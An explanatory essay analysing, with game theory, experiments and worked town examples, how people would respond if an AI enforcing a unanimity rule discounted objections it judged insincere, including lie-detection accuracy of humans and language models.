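# How people respond when an AI discounts objections it judges insincere

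## An AI that waits for objections, and how it might weigh them

Under a unanimity rule, an AI system may take an action only if no affected person's objection to it stands. An objection is a person's statement that the AI should not take the proposed action, and it stands once the AI accepts it. The AI must then either change the plan so that the complaint no longer applies or pay the objector to withdraw it. This rule protects people whom a majority would outvote, but it also makes objecting profitable, so people the action does not affect may object to get paid. An AI that suspects this could give less weight to objections it judges insincere. People who know about the discounting will then change how they object, and whether discounting does more good than harm depends largely on those changes. No direct test of such an AI appears to exist, so the evidence on how people would respond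 comes from comparable settings: game theory, laboratory experiments, institutions that test sincerity, and automated systems that filter public input.

In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, an AI proposes a building project worth 450, in some unit of money, before it pays anyone. The project would harm 5 residents, and another 20 would falsely claim harm if the claim paid. Buying out each standing objection costs 20. If only the 5 harmed residents objected, the AI would pay 100 and the project would leave 350. If all 25 object and the AI counts every objection in full, it would have to pay 500 and the project fails, even though compensating the harmed residents would have taken less than a quarter of its value.

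### Why anyone would want such a rule

The usual case for a veto is that it protects minorities from majorities. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) examined the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements meant to capture what a group agrees on and chooses among them with a majoritarian voting rule. If the system produces 99 neutral drafts that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, a slight majority preference for the insult is enough to make it the group's statement. Chooi and colleagues would instead give each group blocking power in proportion to its size, so that 30% of the participants can rule out a statement if they all rank 70% of the alternatives above it.

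In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to what they call collective consent, the question of which options a society should permit at all, including options open to AI systems. They tried several rules on 319 small elections in which annotators had ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical prompt and could flag answers as unacceptable. In 50 of them, simple majority approval let through at least one answer that a minority with proportional blocking power would have stopped.

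Proportional blocking is much weaker than giving everyone a veto. In the basic version that Dong and colleagues define, a group of *s* people out of *n* can block an option if none of them approves of it and all of them prefer more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. The 5 harmed residents could stop the project only if they agreed that more than 95% of the possible plans were better, and one resident alone would have to prefer more than 99% of them. The threshold is this high because, as the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981, no rule can guarantee groups more than their proportional share without sometimes leaving nothing permitted. A unanimity rule carries that risk and relies on buyouts to break the deadlock, which exposes it to holdouts, people who refuse to agree so that they will be paid.

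The weaker rule also leaves people a reason to feign objections. If the 20 unharmed residents join the 5 and report the same ranking, the group of 25 need only prefer a little over 75% of the plans to the one they oppose. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful and leave the effects of untruthful voting on their rules to future work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) argues that a very powerful AI should be slower to act than to hold back. The AI he proposes works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. It acts where these wishes strongly agree, a condition Yudkowsky called coherence. He wrote that it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", and that the AI should be reluctant to hear a yes and attentive to a no. He reasoned that ruling out a narrow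 set of futures takes less influence over the world than steering everyone into one. For example, if our distant future selves will probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists.

Yudkowsky did make the remark, but it only partly supports a universal veto. He treated opposition as a matter of degree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a faint, confused one held by 60%, and a lone dissenter is not guaranteed to prevail. Later in the same essay he downgraded these rules to optional, partly because they might require "unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could replace the starting rules with better ones.

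The larger difference is that Yudkowsky's AI builds a detailed model of each mind, while under the unanimity rule the AI works from what people say and has to guess at the rest. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, his stock character Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The AI knows the diamond is in box B and concludes that Fred wants box B. In another, Fred says that he must kill Steve because Steve hurts people, and the AI sees from Fred's mind that the hatred came first and the reason afterwards. Nobody could gain by feigning an objection to such an AI. But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, reserves Yudkowsky's proposal for extremely advanced systems whose makers are extremely confident of aligning them, so for now it doesn't remove the need to guess. Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the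 AI's starting point, and buyouts bring back a smaller version of that motive with every decision.

Contractualist ethics, which also supports unanimity, has the same gap. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, which *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adapts for artificial agents, an action is permissible if principles that no one could reasonably reject would justify it. According to *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), the approach is attractive because agreement among the affected parties keeps any one of them from imposing its view on the rest. But the objections in Scanlon's test are reasons that anyone in a given position would have, and the agent imagines them when real negotiation is impractical. An imagined objector has no reason to object insincerely for a payment of 20.

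### What makes an objection sincere

An objection is sincere if the person making it believes in the harm or principle they cite, as strongly as they claim to. It is feigned if they don't believe in that harm or principle, or overstate it, in order to gain something, such as money or a neighbour's goodwill.

An objection is insincere if the person raising it doesn't believe it, even if it turns out to be true. Philosophers who define lying make the same distinction between belief and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates it with a story by Sartre in which a prisoner, meaning to mislead his guards, tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but on the traditional definition the prisoner has still lied. Similarly, a resident who makes up a story about contaminated soil has feigned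 an objection even if a survey later finds contamination.

Overstated harm is harder to handle than invented harm because part of it is real. If a resident expects three weeks of dust but claims it will permanently damage her lungs, her objection is feigned under the definition, yet an AI that ignores it also ignores the dust. Ideally, the AI would reduce her claim to the three weeks of dust she expects. An objection can also mislead without containing a false statement. Someone might truthfully write that his doctor warned him about dust, but omit that the warning was about his workshop. His objection is still feigned because he doesn't believe in the harm it presents.

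A person can be paid to object and still be sincere. Suppose a rival builder pays a resident to object. She is feigning if she has no view of the project and recites a harm she does not expect, but her objection is sincere if she expected the harm all along and the fee only got her to the meeting. A resident who is truly harmed is also sincere, even if she looks forward to receiving the 20. In the town, all 5 sincere objectors stand to gain the same amount as the 20 insincere ones, so the prospect of gain does not distinguish the two groups.

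American courts have also had to judge whether objectors are sincere. In *United States v. Seeger*, a 1965 case about conscientious objection to military service, the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials may not question whether an objector's belief is true but must decide, as a question of fact, whether he truly holds it. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, applies a similar test in its 2021 manual to workers who ask for religious exemptions. Under the manual, employers should ordinarily presume that a worker is sincere. A worker's credibility may suffer if people commonly want the exemption for other reasons, or if the worker earlier requested the same thing for secular reasons, but neither fact is conclusive. An AI could use this legal standard only to judge sincerity. Courts don't decide whether religious doctrine is true, but an AI can and should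 check factual claims, for example by testing the water when someone raises an objection about groundwater.

A resident might sign a campaign group's letter without changing it and believe every line. Her objection is sincere even though she didn't write it. A check that treats identical wording as a sign of bad faith would wrongly judge her objection insincere. It might also pass a feigner who has had coaching, meaning help from people or software in making an objection pass as sincere.

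Two other kinds of objection can look insincere to a sceptical listener. A mistaken objection comes from someone who believes in a harm that will not happen, such as a resident who has misread the plans, thinks the road will cross her garden, and needs to see the right map. A weak objection describes a real but slight harm without exaggerating it, such as a complaint that a new building will be ugly. An AI may have good reason to give either kind little weight, but that reason is the absence or slightness of the harm, not dishonesty. In practice, it is difficult to tell these objections from insincere ones, because an exaggeration and an honest overestimate can be worded identically.

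### Discounting rules and their errors

Three numbers describe a discounting rule. The weight *w* is what remains of an objection once the AI has judged it insincere: at 1 the judgment changes nothing, and at 0 the AI ignores the objection. The miss rate *m* is the share of feigned objections that the AI accepts as sincere. The false discount rate *f* is the share of sincere objections that it wrongly judges insincere. If people make *F* feigned and *S* sincere objections, the total weight the AI must deal with is, on average,

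*F* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*w*] + *S* × [(1 − *f*) + *fw*].

The face-value rule counts every objection in full, whatever the AI suspects about its motive, so *w* is 1 and the total is *F* + *S*.

Now give the AI in the town a check that catches 60% of feigned objections and wrongly discounts 10% of sincere ones, and let it ignore whatever it discounts. So *m* is 0.4, *f* is 0.1 and *w* is 0. If nobody adapts, the averages are these:

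| | Made | Discounted | Standing | Cost of buyouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned | 20 | 12 | 8 | 160 |
| Sincere | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Total | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 250 |

The project can go ahead and leaves 200, whereas the face-value rule would have stopped it, so even a mediocre check brings a large improvement. Feigned objections still make up 64% of those that remain, because feigners outnumbered harmed residents four to one at the start. With 5 feigners instead of 20, the same check would reduce that share to about 31%. The check also rejects an average of 0.5 sincere objections. If its errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the 5 harmed residents is harmed and gets nothing.

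A gentler rule would give some weight to objections the AI doubts. With *w* at 0.5, meaning that a discounted objection is paid half the usual price, the bill rises to 375 and the project has 75 left over. A wrongly doubted resident now gets 10 instead of nothing, but so does everyone the check caught feigning an objection.

These figures all assume that 20 people keep feigning objections as before, but they have no reason to. A feigned objection that used to bring in 20 now succeeds four times in ten, so it brings in 8 on average. If a resident puts the trouble of inventing a story at 12, her best response (the choice that serves her best given what the AI is doing) is to stop. If all 20 are like her, the check has no feigned objections left to catch and only rejects an occasional sincere one. An AI that wants harmed people to get what they are owed would then drop the check, feigning would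 bring in 20 again, and the 20 residents would start again.

With these payoffs, the equilibrium lies somewhere between these two situations, with some feigning and some checking. In equilibrium, neither the objectors nor the AI would gain by changing their behavior, given what the other does. The back-and-forth also depends on the AI being free to stop checking. Under discretionary discounting, the AI reduces each objection's weight by whatever amount it judges best in that case, and revises that judgment as people's behavior changes. An AI that uses committed discounting instead follows a rule fixed in advance, even when departing from it would look better.

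## What happens when every objection counts in full

An AI that follows the face-value rule avoids this back-and-forth because it has no sincerity check to drop or restore. It can still test whether a factual claim is true, but it doesn't judge whether the person making the claim believes it.

The best reason to adopt the face-value rule is that the AI never disbelieves a sincere person. The check described earlier had a 41% chance of leaving at least one of the town's 5 harmed residents with nothing. Under the face-value rule, all 5 get their 20 if the AI can afford the buyouts, and if it can't, the project stops and nobody is harmed. The rule can still waste money and block good projects.

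The AI also doesn't have to work out why people object. To judge sincerity, it would have to collect information about people's finances, friendships and past statements, and decide what an honest objector sounds like. A resident who writes badly could easily fail such a test. When every objection counts in full, a clumsy one carries as much weight as an eloquent one, and nobody has a reason to pay for coaching on how to look sincere.

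### Why people without a grievance would object

The case against the rule starts from the fact that anyone who can stop a project can sell their consent, because the AI would rather pay an objector 20 than give up a project worth 450. If the AI responded to objections only by changing its plans, rather than paying people, an unaffected resident would have little to gain from objecting, though a rival builder might still want the delay.

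The argument also assumes that only the person harmed can tell how bad the harm is. For example, the AI can measure the noise at a bedroom window, but not how much it bothers the person who sleeps there. When instruments or records can settle whether a claim is true, a false one is easier to expose without judging the objector's motive.

People must also gain more from feigning an objection than they give up to do it. If residents would give up 12 to invent a story that brings in 20, and they act whenever they stand to gain, those without a grievance will object.

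In the town, 20 people feign objections. Their objections account for 400 of the 500 that the buyouts would cost, and these alone make the project unaffordable.

An abandoned project pays nobody, including the feigners, so some of them have a reason not to object if they foresee this outcome. The AI can afford 17 feigned objections alongside the 5 sincere ones, at a total cost of 440, but an eighteenth ends the project. If the 20 feigners could coordinate, 17 would object and 3 would not. If each decides alone, there is an equilibrium in which each objects with a probability of about 84%. The project is then abandoned a little more than a third of the time. When it goes ahead, about 70% of its value goes, on average, to people it does not harm.

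### Why agreement gets harder as vetoes multiply

Only the fear of killing the project restrains these residents, and that fear weakens as more people hold a veto. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. They proved that if these gains and losses are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls to zero as the group grows. This happens even in an example where everyone knows the proposal is worthwhile. The result contradicts the "Coase theorem", the idea that people who can bargain freely will always reach the efficient outcome.

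The proof covers every possible scheme of payments, including clever ones, and the town shows why cleverness doesn't help. Suppose the AI tries to make honesty pay by giving each resident who reports no harm a dividend *d* if the project goes ahead. Let *P*₀ be the probability that it goes ahead if an unharmed resident tells the truth, and *P*₁ the probability if she claims to be harmed. She will tell the truth only if

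*d* × *P*₀ ≥ 20 × *P*₁, or equivalently *d* ≥ 20 × *P*₁/*P*₀.

In a group of 3, one more claim might cut the project's chances from 80% to 40%, and a dividend of 10 would be enough to keep an unharmed resident from making a false claim. In a group of 100, one more claim might cut the chances only from 80% to 79%, and the dividend would have to be 19.75. Paying that to 95 unharmed residents, and 20 to each of the 5 harmed ones, would cost about 1,976, more than four times what the project is worth. The AI could make each claim matter more by cancelling the project if there were even slightly too many claims, but then the project would rarely go ahead.

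In a large group, then, the AI has to pay almost everyone as if they were among the worst affected. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the same explanation. People who suffer little must receive enough to stop them from imitating people who suffer a lot, and in a large group these payments add up to more than the project is worth. The town's project is worth 4.5 per resident and would need to be worth about 20 to cover them.

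The version closest to the town comes from a 1989 paper by Rob, according to Neeman (1999) in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*. A firm wants to open a polluting factory and must compensate every resident. The residents exaggerate their dislike of pollution, and in a large enough town the firm cannot pay them all and still make a profit. If the firm had the right to pollute and the residents had to pay it to stop, they would understate their dislike instead, each hoping that the others would pay. Neeman shows that an intermediate arrangement, such as letting residents veto production only above a certain level, can sometimes make honesty worthwhile. So the trouble comes from both how strong each person's veto is and how many people hold one.

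The theorem depends on harms being independent, and often they aren't. In Pesendorfer's example, people form their opinions of a plant that emits ozone-depleting gases from the same scientific findings. A mediator who has heard from everyone else can then estimate the last person's harm better than any one resident could estimate a neighbour's. Pesendorfer proves that this can allow worthwhile projects to go ahead even in large groups. But in the simplest version of the scheme, people who report harm receive money only if everyone reports harm. An unharmed resident thinks this very unlikely, so she has little to gain by lying. In the town, the 5 harmed residents would almost always get nothing, and would have to accept the plan in return for a small chance of a huge payment. An AI that must meet or buy out each standing objection could not use this scheme.

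Weaker correlation among people's preferences doesn't help much. In *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, Lehrer and Neeman (2000) assumed that people know a lot about their neighbours' preferences but little more than anyone else about the group as a whole. If the procedure uses the group's reports without regard to who made them, voluntary agreement still fails in large groups because compensation can't be directed to the particular people who need it.

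As Lehrer and Neeman note, models like these assume that people veto only what would make them worse off. They therefore leave out another cause of deadlock, holdouts who would gain from the project but refuse in order to gain more. The models may also overstate the problem, because they assume that people lie whenever it pays and describe what happens as groups become very large. They show that no payment scheme can make the face-value rule safe for a large population of calculating people, but they don't show how many real residents of a town of 100 would calculate in this way.

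### Bargaining costs and the value of a "no"

Long before these proofs, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) what share of a group should have to agree before it acts. They reasoned that if a decision needs the agreement of *k* people, each member faces two costs. The external cost *E*(*k*) is the harm that other people's decisions may do to her, which falls to zero when *k* is the whole group. The decision cost *D*(*k*) is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises steeply as *k* approaches the whole group because each of the last few people knows that the rest need them. The best rule minimises *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*), which usually means requiring less than unanimity.

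Part of the decision cost comes from people who pretend to oppose a proposal to win concessions. Buchanan and Tullock made this point largely informally. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, modeled it as a game with one proposer and two responders. The proposer has one unit of money to divide and two chances to win agreement. Each responder privately knows what he will get if talks collapse, which is equally likely to be a low or a high amount. If the first proposal fails, talks may collapse at once.

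Suppose the low amount is 0.1, the high amount is 0.3, and a failed first proposal ends the talks 20% of the time. The proposer offers 0.2 to one responder and 0.3 to the other, who accepts. The first responder's amount is low, so 0.2 is twice what he would get without a deal. But if he votes no, he has an 80% chance of getting a second offer. Even if the proposer thinks he is as likely to be bluffing as not, her best second offer is 0.3, because it secures his vote and leaves her 0.4, while 0.1 would leave her 0.6 only half the time. Voting no is therefore worth 0.26 to him on average, more than the 0.2 he was offered, so he refuses an offer he would otherwise have accepted.

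Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one of the two votes. She can give nothing to a responder who says no, so looking hard to please becomes a disadvantage. Piazolo and Vanberg conclude that under unanimity, votes cost more and agreement takes longer.

One person's refusal can also make others less willing to agree. *The “German Vote” and its consequences* (Piazolo, 2024) considers a second responder who sometimes promises to vote yes and then votes no, as Germany did on two laws in the Council of the European Union. This makes the first responder more reluctant to say yes, because if the deal falls through, he has only revealed that he would accept a low offer. A resident who accepts the AI's offer while her neighbours hold out could face the same problem.

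These incentives arise when the AI adjusts its offers based on earlier refusals. If it pays a flat 20 and never raises the offer, a resident can gain by faking an objection, but not by turning down the buyout. However, a flat 20 is too little for anyone whose harm is worth more than that.

A veto may also lead people to share less information before they decide. According to Kellogg Insight's *Majority Rules* (2007), the political economists David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found that committee members are less willing to share private information under unanimity than under majority rule. An AI that counts every objection in full may therefore receive many objections but little information about who would be harmed.

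### Holdouts in the laboratory and in history

The closest experiments concern land assembly, in which a developer needs several neighbouring plots and any owner can refuse to sell. An owner who demands more than her land is worth to her is much like a resident who overstates her harm. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) reviewed such experiments in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* and found that owners often made such demands, and that those who held out earned more. But the developer failed to assemble the land in only 9.8% of cases on average, with a range of 0% to 59.4% across experiments.

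DeSantis and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which a developer bargained with four owners to assemble a site. Each plot was worth between $100,000 and $150,000 to its owner, in experimental currency, and the whole site was worth between $300,000 and $1,250,000 to the developer. Participants knew only their own values. The researchers compared ordinary bargaining with two property taxes meant to discourage holdouts, and both taxes raised the rate of successful assembly by more than 50%. The developer must therefore have succeeded less than two-thirds of the time under ordinary bargaining. Some of those deals should have failed, because the land was worth more to the owners than to the developer in roughly a fifth of the possible draws.

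Giving people time to bargain seems to help them reach a deal. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009), people who knew there would be several rounds bargained more aggressively at first, but nearly all the deals eventually went through. They were less aggressive when delay cost them money. *The holdout problem and urban sprawl* (2011), by the same researchers, varied the number of sellers from one to four and found that the buyer earned less as the number rose. Holding out until the end isn't always profitable, however. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011) had buyers bargain with two sellers who knew each other's values, and found no advantage in being the last to bargain.

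*Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017) found that participants trading land lost 18.8% of the available gains when the buyer had no alternative site and no power to force a sale. Much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little. Letting buyers force a sale did not help, as the loss was 19.4%. Buyers and sellers spent money fighting over the price, and some sellers had to give up land that they valued more than the buyer did. The loss fell to 10.1% when the buyer could turn to a less valuable substitute plot. An AI that meets a refusal may have offered too little, and overriding people can waste as much as bargaining with them.

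These experiments probably understate the problem in the town. They involved a few sellers, who all owned something the buyer needed, so nobody could join the bargaining by inventing a grievance. But residents may be less willing to lie about their health in front of neighbours than laboratory participants are to demand too much from a stranger.

Agreement can also take a very long time when the stakes are real. Owners who drill into the same underground oil reservoir generally agree that they would do better to run it as a single field. Americans first struck oil in 1859, but in 1975, according to figures that Lehrer and Neeman cite, as many as 60% of the oil fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas still lacked a complete agreement of this kind. The owners all had genuine claims, so the case illustrates the difficulty of reaching voluntary agreement more than the problem of feigned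 objections.

The best-known political example is the *liberum veto* of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could by objecting end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Władysław Siciński was the first deputy to break up a session this way, in 1652. Over the next century, powerful nobles and foreign governments learned to pay deputies to object. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto.

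The Sejm shows what can happen when an objection is decisive whatever its motive, but it differs from the town in two ways. Outsiders who wanted deadlock paid the Commonwealth's deputies to object, whereas people in the town object so that the AI will pay them to stop. A buyout fund would not have solved the Commonwealth's problem, because the outsiders could always offer more than a deputy's consent was worth to anyone else. A single objection in the Sejm also destroyed a whole session's work, while an objection in the town affects one project.

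### How many people would lie

All of this depends on how many people would claim a harm they don't believe in. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns more for a higher reported number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person has lied, but researchers can compare the reports with what chance would produce. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the payoffs made little difference. Abeler and his colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

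Suppose only 5 of the 20 unharmed residents would feign an objection. The AI receives 10 objections, buys them out for 200, and goes ahead with 250 left over. It pays every harmed resident in full, and counting every objection costs the 100 that goes to the feigners. With the sincerity check from the earlier example, buyouts would cost 130 on average and leave 320. The check would save 70, with 60 coming from refusing feigners and 10 from refusing people who are really harmed. Many people would think that a poor reason to start judging residents' honesty.

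The result changes if more people are tempted. If people on average give up three-quarters of what they could gain by lying, then about one in four lies when the only choice is between lying and telling the truth. Among all 95 unharmed residents, that would be about 24 feigned objections, well over the 17 that the project can survive. The original assumption of 20 is therefore not especially cynical, and under it most of the town is still honest.

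Die-roll experiments are only a rough guide to how often people feign objections. Someone who misreports a roll is plainly lying, but a resident who says that the noise would be "unbearable" may hardly notice that she is exaggerating, so feigning could be more common than the experiments suggest. It might also be less common, because neighbours who know her could tell that she is exaggerating.

The number of people entitled to object may matter more than how honest each of them is. The same project, with the same 5 harmed residents, can go ahead despite feigned objections from about 18% of unharmed residents in a town of 100, but only about 1.7% in a town of 1,000. If an AI accepted objections from a million people online, 18 feigned objections would still be enough to stop the project.

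## How a known sincerity check changes the number of feigned objections

An AI that cannot afford to buy out every objection could try to identify and ignore the feigned ones. How well this works depends on how accurately it can judge sincerity and how many people still feign objections once they know it is checking. Researchers have measured accuracy many times, though never on objections to an AI's plans. The evidence on how people would adapt is almost all theoretical.

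### How well people and machines detect lies

People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They tended to believe what they were told, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

Software that classifies text seems to do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 models that judged statements by their wording alone. Their average accuracy was 74.4% on a test in which half the statements are lies. The check assumed earlier for the town, which catches 60% of feigned objections and wrongly discounts 10% of sincere ones, would score 75% on such a test, about the same as the average published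 classifier.

Those published scores probably overstate the classifiers' accuracy. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower when researchers tested a model on a dataset it had not been trained on. In some studies it fell to chance when the type of lie changed, for example from false opinions to false intentions. Only about one report in eight used statements that the researchers could fully verify. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. But Loconte and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, so they missed the newest models.

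Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and students' denials that they had cheated. Each time, the researchers gave the model the main principles of one of seven theories of deception, sometimes with passages from the research behind it. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as people. Stronger models now exist and might do better.

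The choice of theory hardly affected accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but it greatly affected how often the models classified statements as truthful. They did so for 88% of statements with truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest, but for only 32% with the verifiability approach, which involves looking for details that someone could check. Whoever writes the AI's instructions may therefore determine, perhaps unintentionally, how many harmed residents it classifies as insincere. The table applies some of these rates to the town's 20 feigned and 5 sincere objections.

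| Judge | Lies caught | Truths doubted | Feigned objections accepted, of 20 | Sincere objections accepted, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 39% | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| Language models, truth-default theory | 13% | 11% | 17.4 | 4.4 |
| Language models, verifiability approach | 78% | 61% | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Check assumed for the town | 60% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |

Before any check, 20% of the town's objections are sincere. The share rises to only 22% among the objections that human judges accept, and to 31% among those accepted with the verifiability approach. A single accuracy figure wouldn't show this, since an AI that called every objection in the town feigned would be right 80% of the time and would pay nobody.

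The opinions about friends are probably the closest match to the objections that most need a sincerity check, because both describe feelings that no instrument can measure. The models were between 50% and 54% accurate on these opinions, whichever theory they used.

### Who gets disbelieved

Some people are more likely than others to be wrongly disbelieved. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a 2008 analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that people believe liars who seem credible more often than truthful people who don't. People also tend to distrust anyone who looks nervous or avoids eye contact. A harmed resident who explains herself badly could therefore do worse than a confident neighbour with an invented story, and she would face the same disadvantage with every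 new project.

An AI may treat some honest people badly even if it only reads their objections and can't see whether they look nervous. Without the added research passages, Markowitz and Levine's models disbelieved 65% to 76% of students who truthfully denied cheating in one set of interviews under five of the seven theories. Under four of those five, the models accepted at least 70% of fake hotel reviews. In an earlier test by the same researchers, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to believe opinions about friends and disbelieve statements in interviews about cheating.

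An objection that a resident sends in unprompted is more like a review than an answer given under interrogation. But if the AI doubts her and asks whether she made it up, her answer will look much more like a student's denial. Questioning people it suspects might therefore make the AI more likely to disbelieve honest people.

### Why a better check can bring more feigning

The table holds the number of feigned objections at 20, but residents who know about the check can change their behavior. Suppose inventing a story now costs a resident 3 instead of 12, perhaps because a chatbot writes it, while a buyout still pays 20. The check correctly flags a share *q* of feigned objections as insincere (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 10% of sincere ones. The AI ignores flagged objections. It considers paying a feigner as bad as ignoring a harmed resident, so it heeds an unflagged objection only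 if it is at least 50% likely to be sincere.

Suppose *q* is 0.6. If the AI heeds every unflagged objection, a feigned one gains a resident 8 on average and costs 3, so all 20 residents feign. On average, 8 feigned objections and 4.5 sincere ones then pass the check. Only 36% of unflagged objections are sincere, so the AI stops heeding them. Feigning is then no longer worthwhile, and the same kind of back-and-forth as before begins.

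In equilibrium, each of the 20 residents feigns with some probability *x*, and the AI heeds each unflagged objection with some probability *r*. The AI will heed some unflagged objections and ignore others only if it has no reason to prefer either, which means that feigned and sincere objections must get past the check in equal numbers:

20 × *x* × (1 − *q*) = 4.5, so *x* = 4.5 / (20(1 − *q*)).

Similarly, a resident will sometimes feign and sometimes not only if the average gain equals the cost:

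20 × (1 − *q*) × *r* = 3, so *r* = 3 / (20(1 − *q*)).

Raising the catch rate *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 halves 1 − *q*, which doubles the feigning rate *x* from 0.28 to 0.56 and the probability *r* from 0.19 to 0.375. Passing a better check is stronger evidence of sincerity, so the AI can trust unflagged objections more. This makes feigning more attractive, so more residents feign until half of the unflagged objections are again false.

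The next table shows the equilibrium at several catch rates. Its last column is the number of harmed residents the AI ignores plus the number of feigners it pays.

| Catch rate | Residents who feign, of 20 | Unflagged objections heeded | Harmed residents paid, of 5 | Feigners paid | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 19% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 60% | 11.3 | 38% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 100% | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
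| 90% | 0.6 | 100% | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Going from 20% to 60% doubles the number of both harmed residents and feigners the AI pays. The AI makes 5 mistakes at either percentage, the same number as if it ignored everyone.

Above a catch rate of 77.5%, fewer than 4.5 feigned objections get past the check even if all 20 residents feign, so the AI heeds every unflagged objection. At 80%, a feigned objection brings in 4 on average and costs 3. This leaves feigners better off than under a weaker check, when their gains only just covered their costs.

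Above 85%, a feigned objection yields less than 3 even if the AI heeds every unflagged objection, so feigning nearly disappears. A little feigning remains because, if nobody feigned, every flagged objection would be sincere and the AI would have reason to heed flagged objections too.

The 85% threshold depends on the cost of feigning an objection. At the original cost of 12, a catch rate above 40% would deter most feigners. A check that works while stories are hard to invent could therefore start to attract false objections once stories become easy to invent. The language models in Markowitz and Levine's study sometimes caught more than 85% of lies, but they also disbelieved many honest statements. With the verifiability approach and the added research passages, they caught 88.5% of false opinions about friends and disbelieved 87% of honest ones.

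The result also depends on how sceptical the AI is. Suppose it would rather pay four feigners than ignore one harmed resident, so it heeds any unflagged objection that has at least a 20% chance of being sincere. At any catch rate from 20% to just under 85%, all 20 residents feign and the AI heeds every unflagged objection, so a better check cannot increase the number of feigners. Raising the catch rate from 20% to 60% halves the number of feigners paid, from 16 to 8, while an average of 4.5 harmed residents are still paid.

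Holm (2004), in *Detection Biases in Bluffing*, found a similar effect in a simpler game. One player sees which of two equally likely things is true and makes a statement about it, and the other guesses whether the statement is honest. If the second player detects a share π of lies, the first lies with probability 1/(2 − π). That is half the time with no detection and 71% of the time when π is 0.6. The second player still benefits, guessing correctly 71% of the time instead of 50%. The first player wins whenever the second is wrong, so unlike a harmed resident, he is happy to tell the truth and be disbelieved.

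Holm also points out that the players only need to believe in the detector. An AI that exaggerated how often it catches feigned objections might deter people from making them for a while, but they could learn the truth by comparing their experiences.

### When objectors act as a group

The town's 20 residents decide separately. An organised group can do better, because it can choose how often to feign objections and keep them just believable enough. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, studied a sender who commits to a messaging strategy before learning the facts. Their example is a government that always wants war and must persuade voters that a particular war is a good idea.

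A residents' association that comments on many projects could be in a similar position. Let μ be the share of projects about which it has a real grievance, and let *t* be how likely a grievance must be before the AI heeds the association. The association always objects when it has a grievance, and it also objects to a share *y* of the other projects. The check catches a share *q* of these feigned objections and never flags a sincere one. The AI heeds an unflagged objection if

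μ / (μ + (1 − μ) × *y* × (1 − *q*)) ≥ *t*.

The association raises *y* until the two sides are equal. If μ is 1/3 and *t* is 1/2, it feigns an objection to half of the harmless projects when there is no check, to two-thirds of them when the check catches 25% of lies, and to all of them when it catches 50%. At that point it has no more feigned objections to add. The general formula for this threshold is

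*q̄* = 1 − μ(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − μ)).

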